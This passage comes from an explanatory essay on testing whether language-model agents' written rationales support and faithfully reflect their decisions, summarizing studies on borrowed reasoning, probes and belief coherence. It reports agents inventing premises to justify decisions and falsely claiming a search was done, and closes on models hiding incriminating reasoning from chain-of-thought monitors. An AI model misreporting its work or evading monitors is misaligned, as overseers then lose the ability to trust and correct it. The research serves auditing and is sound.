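*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test in a small text maze. An agent based on the model gpt-oss-20b had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal, moving left, right, up or down at each step. The maze has 39 open cells and the agent sees all of it, so the researchers knew the best moves everywhere.

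One test combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another decision that had led to a different move, then had the model choose a move. In the 396 combinations, the borrowed text covered roughly the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the original reasoning. On average, the model gave a probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the move that belonged to the borrowed reasoning, and only 0.13 to 0.17 to the move that belonged to the prompt. Random choice would give each of the four possible moves a probability of 0.25.

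The model therefore took the action that the borrowed reasoning led to, even though the prompt showed a different position. This agent's written reasoning influenced its decision rather than only explaining it afterward. Similarly, a shop agent that writes a wrong delivery date early in its reasoning might act on that date even though it can still see the carrier's record, but nobody has tested this.

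But the borrowed text could have influenced the agent through its conclusions rather than its premises. Okcu and colleagues also added a sentence asserting that the model's second choice was correct. This changed the choice in every case where the model had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases. If a bare assertion can change the agent's choice, the success of borrowed reasoning doesn't show that the agent drew an inference from it.

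Other results suggest that premises are less closely connected to decisions. The researchers interrupted the reasoning at many points and asked the model for its preferred move and for facts about the maze, such as whether there was a wall to its left. The preferred move changed 682 times, but the correctness of the reported facts changed in only 14 of those cases. In three other cases, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its chosen direction but moved into the wall anyway. These three cases belong in the top right cell of the earlier table, which is for correct premises and a wrong decision.

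All of this comes from one fairly small model in a single maze, and the researchers forced the model to answer partway through its reasoning. It is good evidence that written reasoning can drive a decision, but it can't show how often an agent's premises do so in ordinary work.

### A test of support

These experiments supply most of the parts for a test of whether an agent's reasons support its later decisions. The test below is a proposal, since no study described here has run all of it.

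1. *Choose a premise and its rivals.* The ledger of a run supplies both when the agent has contradicted itself, as it did with 3 March and 20 February. If the agent has written only one date, the evaluator can use a plausible mistake as the rival.
2. *Write later cases that turn on the premise.* On 28 March, any time limit from 25 to 35 days separates the two delivery dates. A 60-day limit doesn't, but a few such cases are useful as controls. Hase and Potts selected for informative cases in a different way, by keeping generated questions on which the predictor and the model disagreed about the answer.
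3. *Fix the cases in advance and hide them from the agent.* An agent that sees them while writing its rationale could simply add the answers to it. If developers train on such a test, they also need fresh types of cases for the final measurement. Hase and Potts kept six kinds of cue out of training for this purpose.
4. *Ask readers to decide the later cases with and without the rationale.* They should know the shop's rules and the agent's first decision but not the carrier's record, or they would decide from the true date. They also need the option of answering that they can't tell. Several of the studies above compared predictions with and without an explanation, but their readers were predicting a model, not looking for the right decision.
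5. *Let the agent decide the same cases.* The evaluator copies the run and continues each copy with one request, many times over. Karvonen and colleagues sampled 30 responses per version of a prompt, and a complete investigation with 5 to 15 edits cost them one to two dollars.
6. *Swap the premise.* In further copies, the evaluator replaces 3 March with 20 February wherever the agent wrote it and changes nothing else. If the agent reasons from the date, its decisions on the return and the price match should change, while those on the exchange and the credit should stay the same.

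The swap avoids the weakness of the sentence that Okcu and colleagues added, because a date doesn't recommend any action. If all four decisions became refusals, the agent would be reacting to something other than the logic of the date, perhaps a general impression that the purchase was long ago. The evaluator also has to decide whether the agent may use its tools, since allowing them tests whether the agent would catch the mistake in normal use, while withholding them shows the effect of the written premise alone.

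The comparison with a reader who sees no rationale matters because that reader can already get some later decisions right. Someone who knows only that the agent approved the first return, and trusts that decision, can infer that the parcel arrived within the last 30 days. That is enough to decide the kettle's return and exchange correctly. Guessing the other two requests by coin flip brings the average to three right decisions out of four. The rationale with 3 March raises this to four, so it adds only one right decision on average.

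Someone who knows only that the agent refused the credit can infer that the parcel arrived by 5 March. That settles the credit for the kettle, but they have to guess the other three decisions, so they get 2.5 of the four right on average. The agent's refusal was correct, yet someone who also reads its rationale, which gives the date as 20 February, gets only two right and would do better without it. By Mayne and colleagues' formula, the gain is 1 for a rationale with the true date and −1/3 for the one with the false date.

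This proposal adds a comparison with the right decision. Chen and colleagues and the later studies check predictions only against what the model did. An agent that consistently used 20 February would score well on their measures, because its mistakes would be predictable from its rationale.

### Choosing fair cases

A critic can make almost any false premise look useless by testing it only where it fails. Of the four requests about the kettle, two have answers that depend on which date is right, and on those two the support for 20 February is zero. On a random sample of the shop's requests, support might be 90% or more, because few of them depend on whether a parcel arrived 25 or 36 days ago. Both figures are correct, but the second also reflects how often the date affects the answer. An evaluator should report them separately and state how the cases were chosen.

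Cases can also be too close to the original decision or too far from it. The kettle's return is too close for a reader who knows about the first return, because the reader can predict the answer from the earlier decision alone. Mayne and colleagues illustrate the opposite problem with an example from Chen and colleagues. A model explains that a hummingbird is heavier than a pea because the hummingbird weighs two grams and the pea weighs one. If the next question is whether a pea weighs the same as a dollar bill, the reader needs to know what weight the model would give for a dollar bill, and the explanation doesn't include that.

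Mayne and colleagues took their cases from real data sets to avoid unnatural ones. They found that an earlier method for editing questions had produced patient descriptions that were medically inconsistent. A company could similarly draw later cases from its own records and change only the dates or amounts necessary for the test.

Writing test cases from scratch can be difficult. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to open-ended writing by splitting each explanation into small pieces of information and checking which pieces reappeared in the model's next output. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the test cases. For news summaries, the explanation applied to 74 of 76 cases. For medical advice, it applied to only 52 of 90, because a slightly different set of symptoms can call for different advice. Precision was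 also lower for medical advice, at 51% to 59%, compared with 81% to 89% for summaries. Testing an agent that writes plans or letters will probably involve more of these difficulties than testing one that approves and refuses requests.

Whether explanations seem to help can depend on which cases are tested. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations did not improve volunteers' guesses on average when language models wrote the follow-up questions, but they led to gains of 2 to 6 points when the researchers constructed the questions by fixed rules, such as adding background facts. These differences are uncertain, with 100 guesses for each type of question, but they are as large as the overall effect.

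### Rationales that imply nothing

An agent can avoid a bad support score by saying very little. "This request complies with our policy" is true of the first return and implies nothing about the price match. If the evaluator leaves out every case where readers can't tell what the rationale implies, such a rationale may get a perfect score on the few that remain. Chen and colleagues' generality measure doesn't fully solve this, because it measures the variety of the remaining cases, not their number.

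It would be unfair to fail an agent just for leaving a fact out of its rationale. An agent that refuses the credit because "the carrier's record shows delivery before 5 March" has given a true and sufficient reason, even without the exact date. A developer who penalised the omission would soon get agents that fill their rationales with every fact they have seen.

The better solution is to report what share of cases the rationale leads readers to decide rightly, what share it leads them to decide wrongly, and what share it leaves open. Of the four requests about the kettle, the rationale with 3 March leads readers to decide all four rightly, while the one with 20 February leads them to decide two rightly and two wrongly. The reason that mentions only delivery before 5 March leads them to decide one rightly and leaves three open. An evaluator should worry about the cases that readers would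 decide wrongly. Open cases matter mainly when someone else has to continue the work from the agent's notes.

Readers will sometimes disagree about what a rationale implies. Chen and colleagues asked a model whether a monkey would outlive a human, and it answered by comparing their average lifespans. Some people thought this explanation also applied to whether turtles outlive sharks, since it shows a method, while others thought it didn't, because it gives no lifespan for either animal. Agreement between people was only moderate in that experiment (a kappa of 0.50) and lower in another (0.27). Giving readers the shop's rules removes much of this ambiguity for dates and amounts. For a premise such as "the customer seems honest", an evaluator would need several readers for each case, and should treat any case they disagree on as one the rationale leaves open.

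## Can the written reasoning be trusted as evidence?

A checker that compares dates and a reader who works out what the agent's written reasons imply both rely on those reasons being the ones it acted on. But the agent that refused the late-delivery credit may have settled on the refusal before it wrote "20 February". *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a written rationale reflects what produced the decision. If rationales are often unfaithful, a contradiction between them may be weak evidence of how the agent decides. The agent might have relied on 3 March for both requests and written a wrong date only when explaining the second. Consistent rationales could also hide inconsistent decision-making, for example if an agent always cites 3 March but actually approves requests from polite customers and refuses the rest.

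The two dates conflict even if the objection is right, and anyone can confirm that from the trace. But the objection could undermine the inference that the agent's decision-making is confused, because that inference depends on how the agent produces its rationales.

### Tampering with the reasoning

The standard tests of faithfulness come from Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. A *chain of thought* is the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Lanham's team at Anthropic altered it in four ways and recorded whether the answer changed:

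- They cut the reasoning off after each sentence and asked for an answer straight away.
- They inserted a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue from there.
- They reworded the reasoning, in case the original wording carried hidden information.
- They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, in case the model only benefited from the extra computation.

On one math problem, a model's answer followed its written reasoning even after researchers inserted a mistake. In the problem, 30% of a population own a television and 24% of those own at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the written reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which wasn't among the options, and chose 4.67%.

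Writing out the complete reasoning changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on algebra problems, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Dots in place of the reasoning didn't improve accuracy, and reworded reasoning worked about as well as the original. On most tasks, larger and more capable models depended less on their written reasoning. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its reasoning more when it can't do the task without it.

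No single test can prove that a rationale is faithful, since each rules out only one way of being unfaithful. If the answer stays the same after the reasoning is cut, that doesn't prove the rationale is unfaithful either. A shop clerk may see at a glance that a parcel from 3 March is still within the return period, and then truthfully give that as the reason.

### Reading the answer in advance

Researchers can now look for a model's answer in its internal activity before it writes anything. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) gave yes-or-no questions to five small models (1.5 to 9 billion parameters). They recorded each model's internal activity at the last point before its reasoning began and trained a *probe*, a simple predictor, to guess the final answer from it. The probe's scores use the same ranking measure as the failure predictors,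 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Task | Probe score across the five models | Average change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99 to 1.00 | +1.2 points |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99 to 1.00 | −0.2 points |
| Judging sentences about sport | 0.81 to 0.96 | +9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.69 to 0.88 | +9.7 points |

On tasks where reasoning hardly affected accuracy, the probe could predict the answer almost perfectly. It did much worse on logical deduction, which is probably closer to counting days to check a return against a policy.

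A high score doesn't prove that the model has already decided. The probe may be detecting features of the question that may point to the answer. Cox and colleagues think their probes pick up general concepts such as "impossible", whose presence is enough to determine the answer. A more direct test was to replace the reasoning with dots for questions the model had answered correctly. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, at most a fifth of the answers changed.

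They also pushed each model's internal activity in the direction that the probe had found. This flipped answers more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction. One model had correctly judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi to be implausible. After the push, it judged the sentence plausible, giving as its reason that Messi is a basketball player. In other cases, the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow from them.

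The Messi example suggests how a run like the one with the parcel could happen. If the agent decides to refuse before it writes its reasoning, any date before the promised one will justify the refusal, so the agent may supply one it never read. However, the researchers applied the push throughout the response, including at the final answer, so some of its effect on the answer may have been direct. In one model trained to reason at length, they could sometimes read the answer in advance but had little success changing it.

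### A secret that the model doesn't keep

A model can also make consistent statements without a fixed commitment behind them. In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) had models play a version of twenty questions. The model secretly chose one of ten numbers or objects and answered yes-or-no questions about it. After each answer, the researchers copied the conversation and asked in the copy which item the model had chosen.

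A judge model found no contradictions in GPT-4o's answers, but the number GPT-4o named in the copies changed on 43% of turns, and the object changed on 23%. Without extended reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet named a different number after every turn, and its answers also had no visible contradictions.

Luo and colleagues describe this as an internal goal that drifts. A simpler reading is that the model never chose a secret number. It wrote nothing down, so each copy may just have picked a number that fitted the answers so far. Either way, someone who saw only the answers would wrongly conclude that they were all based on one number. The models did much better at keeping to a target that appeared in the conversation. That is reassuring about premises an agent has written down, but less so about those it leaves unstated, such as how it interprets a vague rule.

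### Better estimates than the model reports

A model's statements can also be less accurate than the information it has available. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) studied three open-weight models in repeated games with two possible moves, a form of poker, and a game in which players try to identify an impostor. In each game, the model had to infer something hidden, such as an opponent's strategy or card. The researchers asked the model directly about the hidden fact, and they also trained probes to predict it from the model's internal activity just before it moved. They call the probe's estimate the model's *internal belief*.

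Internal beliefs were more accurate than stated ones in four of five comparisons. The exception was a secret word, for which the researchers had to use a different and probably weaker type of probe.

They also tested whether beliefs changed correctly as evidence arrived. Suppose an opponent is one of two types. Let $b_t(1)$ and $b_t(2)$ be the model's probabilities for the two types after round $t$, and let $\pi_1(a_t)$ and $\pi_2(a_t)$ be the chances that each type would make the move $a_t$ that the model has just seen. Bayes' rule requires

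$$\log\frac{b_t(1)}{b_t(2)} - \log\frac{b_{t-1}(1)}{b_{t-1}(2)} = \log\frac{\pi_1(a_t)}{\pi_2(a_t)}$$

For example, if the first type plays A 80% of the time and the second 40%, seeing A should double the odds on the first type. The researchers measured coherence as the correlation between the two sides across many games. The coherence of internal beliefs started well above that of stated beliefs but fell to less than half its starting value by the tenth round of the repeated games, and by the third turn of the other two. The coherence of stated beliefs also declined. In later rounds, the models reacted too weakly to new evidence.

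The models also made poor use of their internal beliefs. In about 95% of the repeated games, a model would have earned more by choosing the best move given its internal belief than it did with its own play.

The word "belief" may overstate what the probes measure. The researchers trained each probe on the true hidden facts, while the model had to answer without such training, so a probe can extract information that the model never uses. To check that the probe wasn't doing the inference itself, Sobotka and colleagues trained the same kind of predictor on the raw facts in the prompt. This predictor performed nearly as well as the probe only for the opponent's strategy. The study also compares two kinds of estimate and doesn't test whether written rationales are faithful. Still, it gives a reason to expect that stated premises will sometimes misrepresent what an agent could have known, and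 that short tests will miss a later loss of coherence.

### Why the contradiction is still a defect

These studies weaken the case for treating a rationale as a record of how the agent decided, but they affect contradictory and consistent rationales differently. If the agent writes 3 March for one request and 20 February for another, either it relied on both dates or at least one rationale misreports what it relied on. An evaluator can't tell which, but the contradiction still shows a fault in either the agent's reasoning or its account of that reasoning. Two rationales that agree on 3 March are much weaker evidence that the agent reasoned consistently, because it could write the same date twice without using it.

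Other people and programs also act on what the agent writes, even if it doesn't reflect how the agent decided. Suppose a colleague takes over the conversation and reads the second rationale before the customer asks to return the kettle. The colleague counts from 20 February and refuses the return. The effect on the customer is the same whether or not the agent used that date when it refused the credit.

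An agent often reads its own earlier rationales, because they stay in the trace while it works on later steps, and they can strongly affect what it does next. When Cox and colleagues replaced correct reasoning about anachronisms with reasoning for the wrong answer, every model changed more than half of its answers, although the models had hardly needed their own reasoning for those questions. Sobotka and colleagues found that a model's internal belief affected its moves more strongly when it was written into the prompt, though the moves weren't consistently better. In the maze experiment by Okcu and colleagues, a model also followed reasoning borrowed from another position. An agent that makes up a date to justify one decision can therefore end up basing its next decision on that date.

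This reply doesn't apply when nobody reads the trace and the agent starts each request afresh, because an unfaithful rationale then can't affect a later decision. An evaluator who wants to know about the decisions in that case needs evidence from outside the rationale.

### Inferring beliefs from choices

One source of such evidence is the pattern of an agent's choices. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single number, a degree of belief, can predict how a model answers many questions about the same unknown. They used 500 cases in each of three settings: whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher result. Each model answered 16 prompts about every case, giving a probability for some and a decision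 for others.

Many of the decisions came in matched sets of three. In one set, the first prompt was an instruction to order a kidney test if the chance of disease was above one in three. In the second, missing the disease was twice as bad as a false alarm. The third was a bet that gained two points if the patient had the disease and lost one otherwise. Someone who maximises the expected result would switch from no to yes at a probability of one third in all three.

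Let $z$ be the inferred degree of belief and $P_j$ the chance that the model chooses yes in decision $j$. Smolin and Wilder assume that

$$\log\frac{P_j}{1-P_j} = \alpha_j + \beta_j\log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

so a stronger belief always makes yes more likely. The two constants $\alpha_j$ and $\beta_j$ allow for a different switching point and a different amount of randomness in each decision. The researchers estimated $z$ from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. If no single $z$ could do this, the choices had no common belief behind them.

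For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where chance is 50%. Weaker models did much worse, and often acted only at a higher probability when the decision was presented as a bet. The strongest models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, showed little of this shift. For the best models, the answer to a single question about the probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. These results give more reason to trust stated beliefs than the results from strategic play do, though the two studies use different models and different definitions of belief.

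In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each write five pieces of reasoning about each case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers to the same case came from which piece of reasoning the model had written first. All five pieces began from the same prompt, so the written reasoning must have influenced the answers.

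An evaluator could apply the method to later requests like those about the kettle, but it would detect only differences that affect the agent's choices. The two original decisions about the parcel would look coherent, and requests with other deadlines would narrow the date the agent had in mind only to a range. The method also needs many answers to each case, and Smolin and Wilder have tried it only on single decisions about a yes-or-no unknown, with no tools and no long run of earlier steps.

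### Checking what the agent looked up

*GroundEval* uses a different kind of evidence, the record of an agent's searches and the documents it opened. It calls a right answer reached by an invalid route "state-invalid correct". For example, an agent might rely on a document dated after the moment the question is about, or on one that the employee it is acting for isn't allowed to read. It might also claim that something doesn't exist without looking in the obvious places.

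A program checks the record against a list of required searches, permitted documents and dates, which a person has reviewed. It then combines a score for the answer with a score for the route:

$$S = (w_a S_{\text{answer}} + w_r S_{\text{route}})(1 - v)^2$$

Here $v$ is the share of tool calls that broke a rule on access or dates. If half of the calls break a rule, the score falls to a quarter of what it would otherwise be. The weights depend on the type of question. For claims that something is missing, the answer has a weight of 0.3 and the route has a weight of 0.7.

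In one test, an agent had to say whether a colleague's page existed on a simulated company's internal wiki. The page existed, but the agent reported that it didn't, without ever opening it. Two judge models that saw only the question and the response gave it 0.90 and 0.85. *GroundEval* gave 0 for the answer and 0.273 for how the agent reached it, for a combined score of 0.191.

The example shows that a judge can't tell whether an agent did the searching it describes. It is weaker evidence against outcome grading, because the answer was wrong and an answer key would have caught it. The other two worked examples also ended in wrong answers. The tests involved one model and 96 questions about an invented company. The results don't include a count of right answers reached by invalid routes, so we can't judge how often outcome grading misses such cases.

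The method also can't detect what an agent concludes from a document it has opened. If the agent in the parcel run had opened the carrier's record before both decisions, it would pass, even though it then wrote 20 February. Information pasted into the agent's instructions doesn't appear among its tool calls. The method also doesn't check for a required search that the reviewer forgot to list.

### When developers train on the check

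A check on rationales becomes less informative once developers reward models for passing it. An agent that loses marks for contradictory dates could learn to improve its score by using one date throughout, but also by leaving dates out of its rationales or repeating whichever date it wrote first.

Luo and colleagues found that a model's visible consistency and the stability of its choice can improve separately. They trained Qwen-2.5-14B on games of twenty questions that contained no visible contradictions. They trained one version to imitate the responses in those games, and penalized another when its probabilities for the secret number moved away from their starting values.

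| Training | Games with a visible contradiction | Turns on which the number changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 37% |
| Imitation | 14% | 32% |
| Penalty for moving away | 100% | 14% |
| Both | 95% | 14% |

Imitation removed most of the visible contradictions but left the hidden changes nearly as common as before. The penalty did the reverse. This is a small demonstration of what can happen, since the percentages in the first column look like fractions of only 21 games and neither version was trained on a consistency checker's verdicts. In a related failure, Wang and colleagues rewarded a grader only for matching experts' reasons, and its verdicts began to contradict its own rationale.

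The same concern affects how AI companies train their models. OpenAI says it keeps automated graders from scoring the chain of thought during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. A model rewarded for reasoning that looks good may learn to omit incriminating thoughts while still misbehaving. OpenAI has a practical interest in avoiding this because it found in an earlier study that a monitor with access to a coding agent's reasoning and actions was very good at spotting attempts to cheat on software tests.

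Companies have accidentally graded models' chains of thought during training. OpenAI disclosed that this happened in some training of its recent models. Its analysis included evidence that the accident had not made the models' reasoning harder to monitor, and Redwood Research mostly agreed with the analysis in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. Anthropic reported a similar mistake, which exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward calculation. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, the error affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time.

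Written reasoning can also become less useful as models become more capable. OpenAI had earlier welcomed its models' limited control over their written reasoning in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that Astra controls its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its reasoning is harder to monitor. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol.

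These monitors look for misconduct, so the statement doesn't show whether Astra's premises contradict one another more or less often. But a model that can selectively omit parts of its reasoning can also omit the premise that would expose a contradiction. OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.
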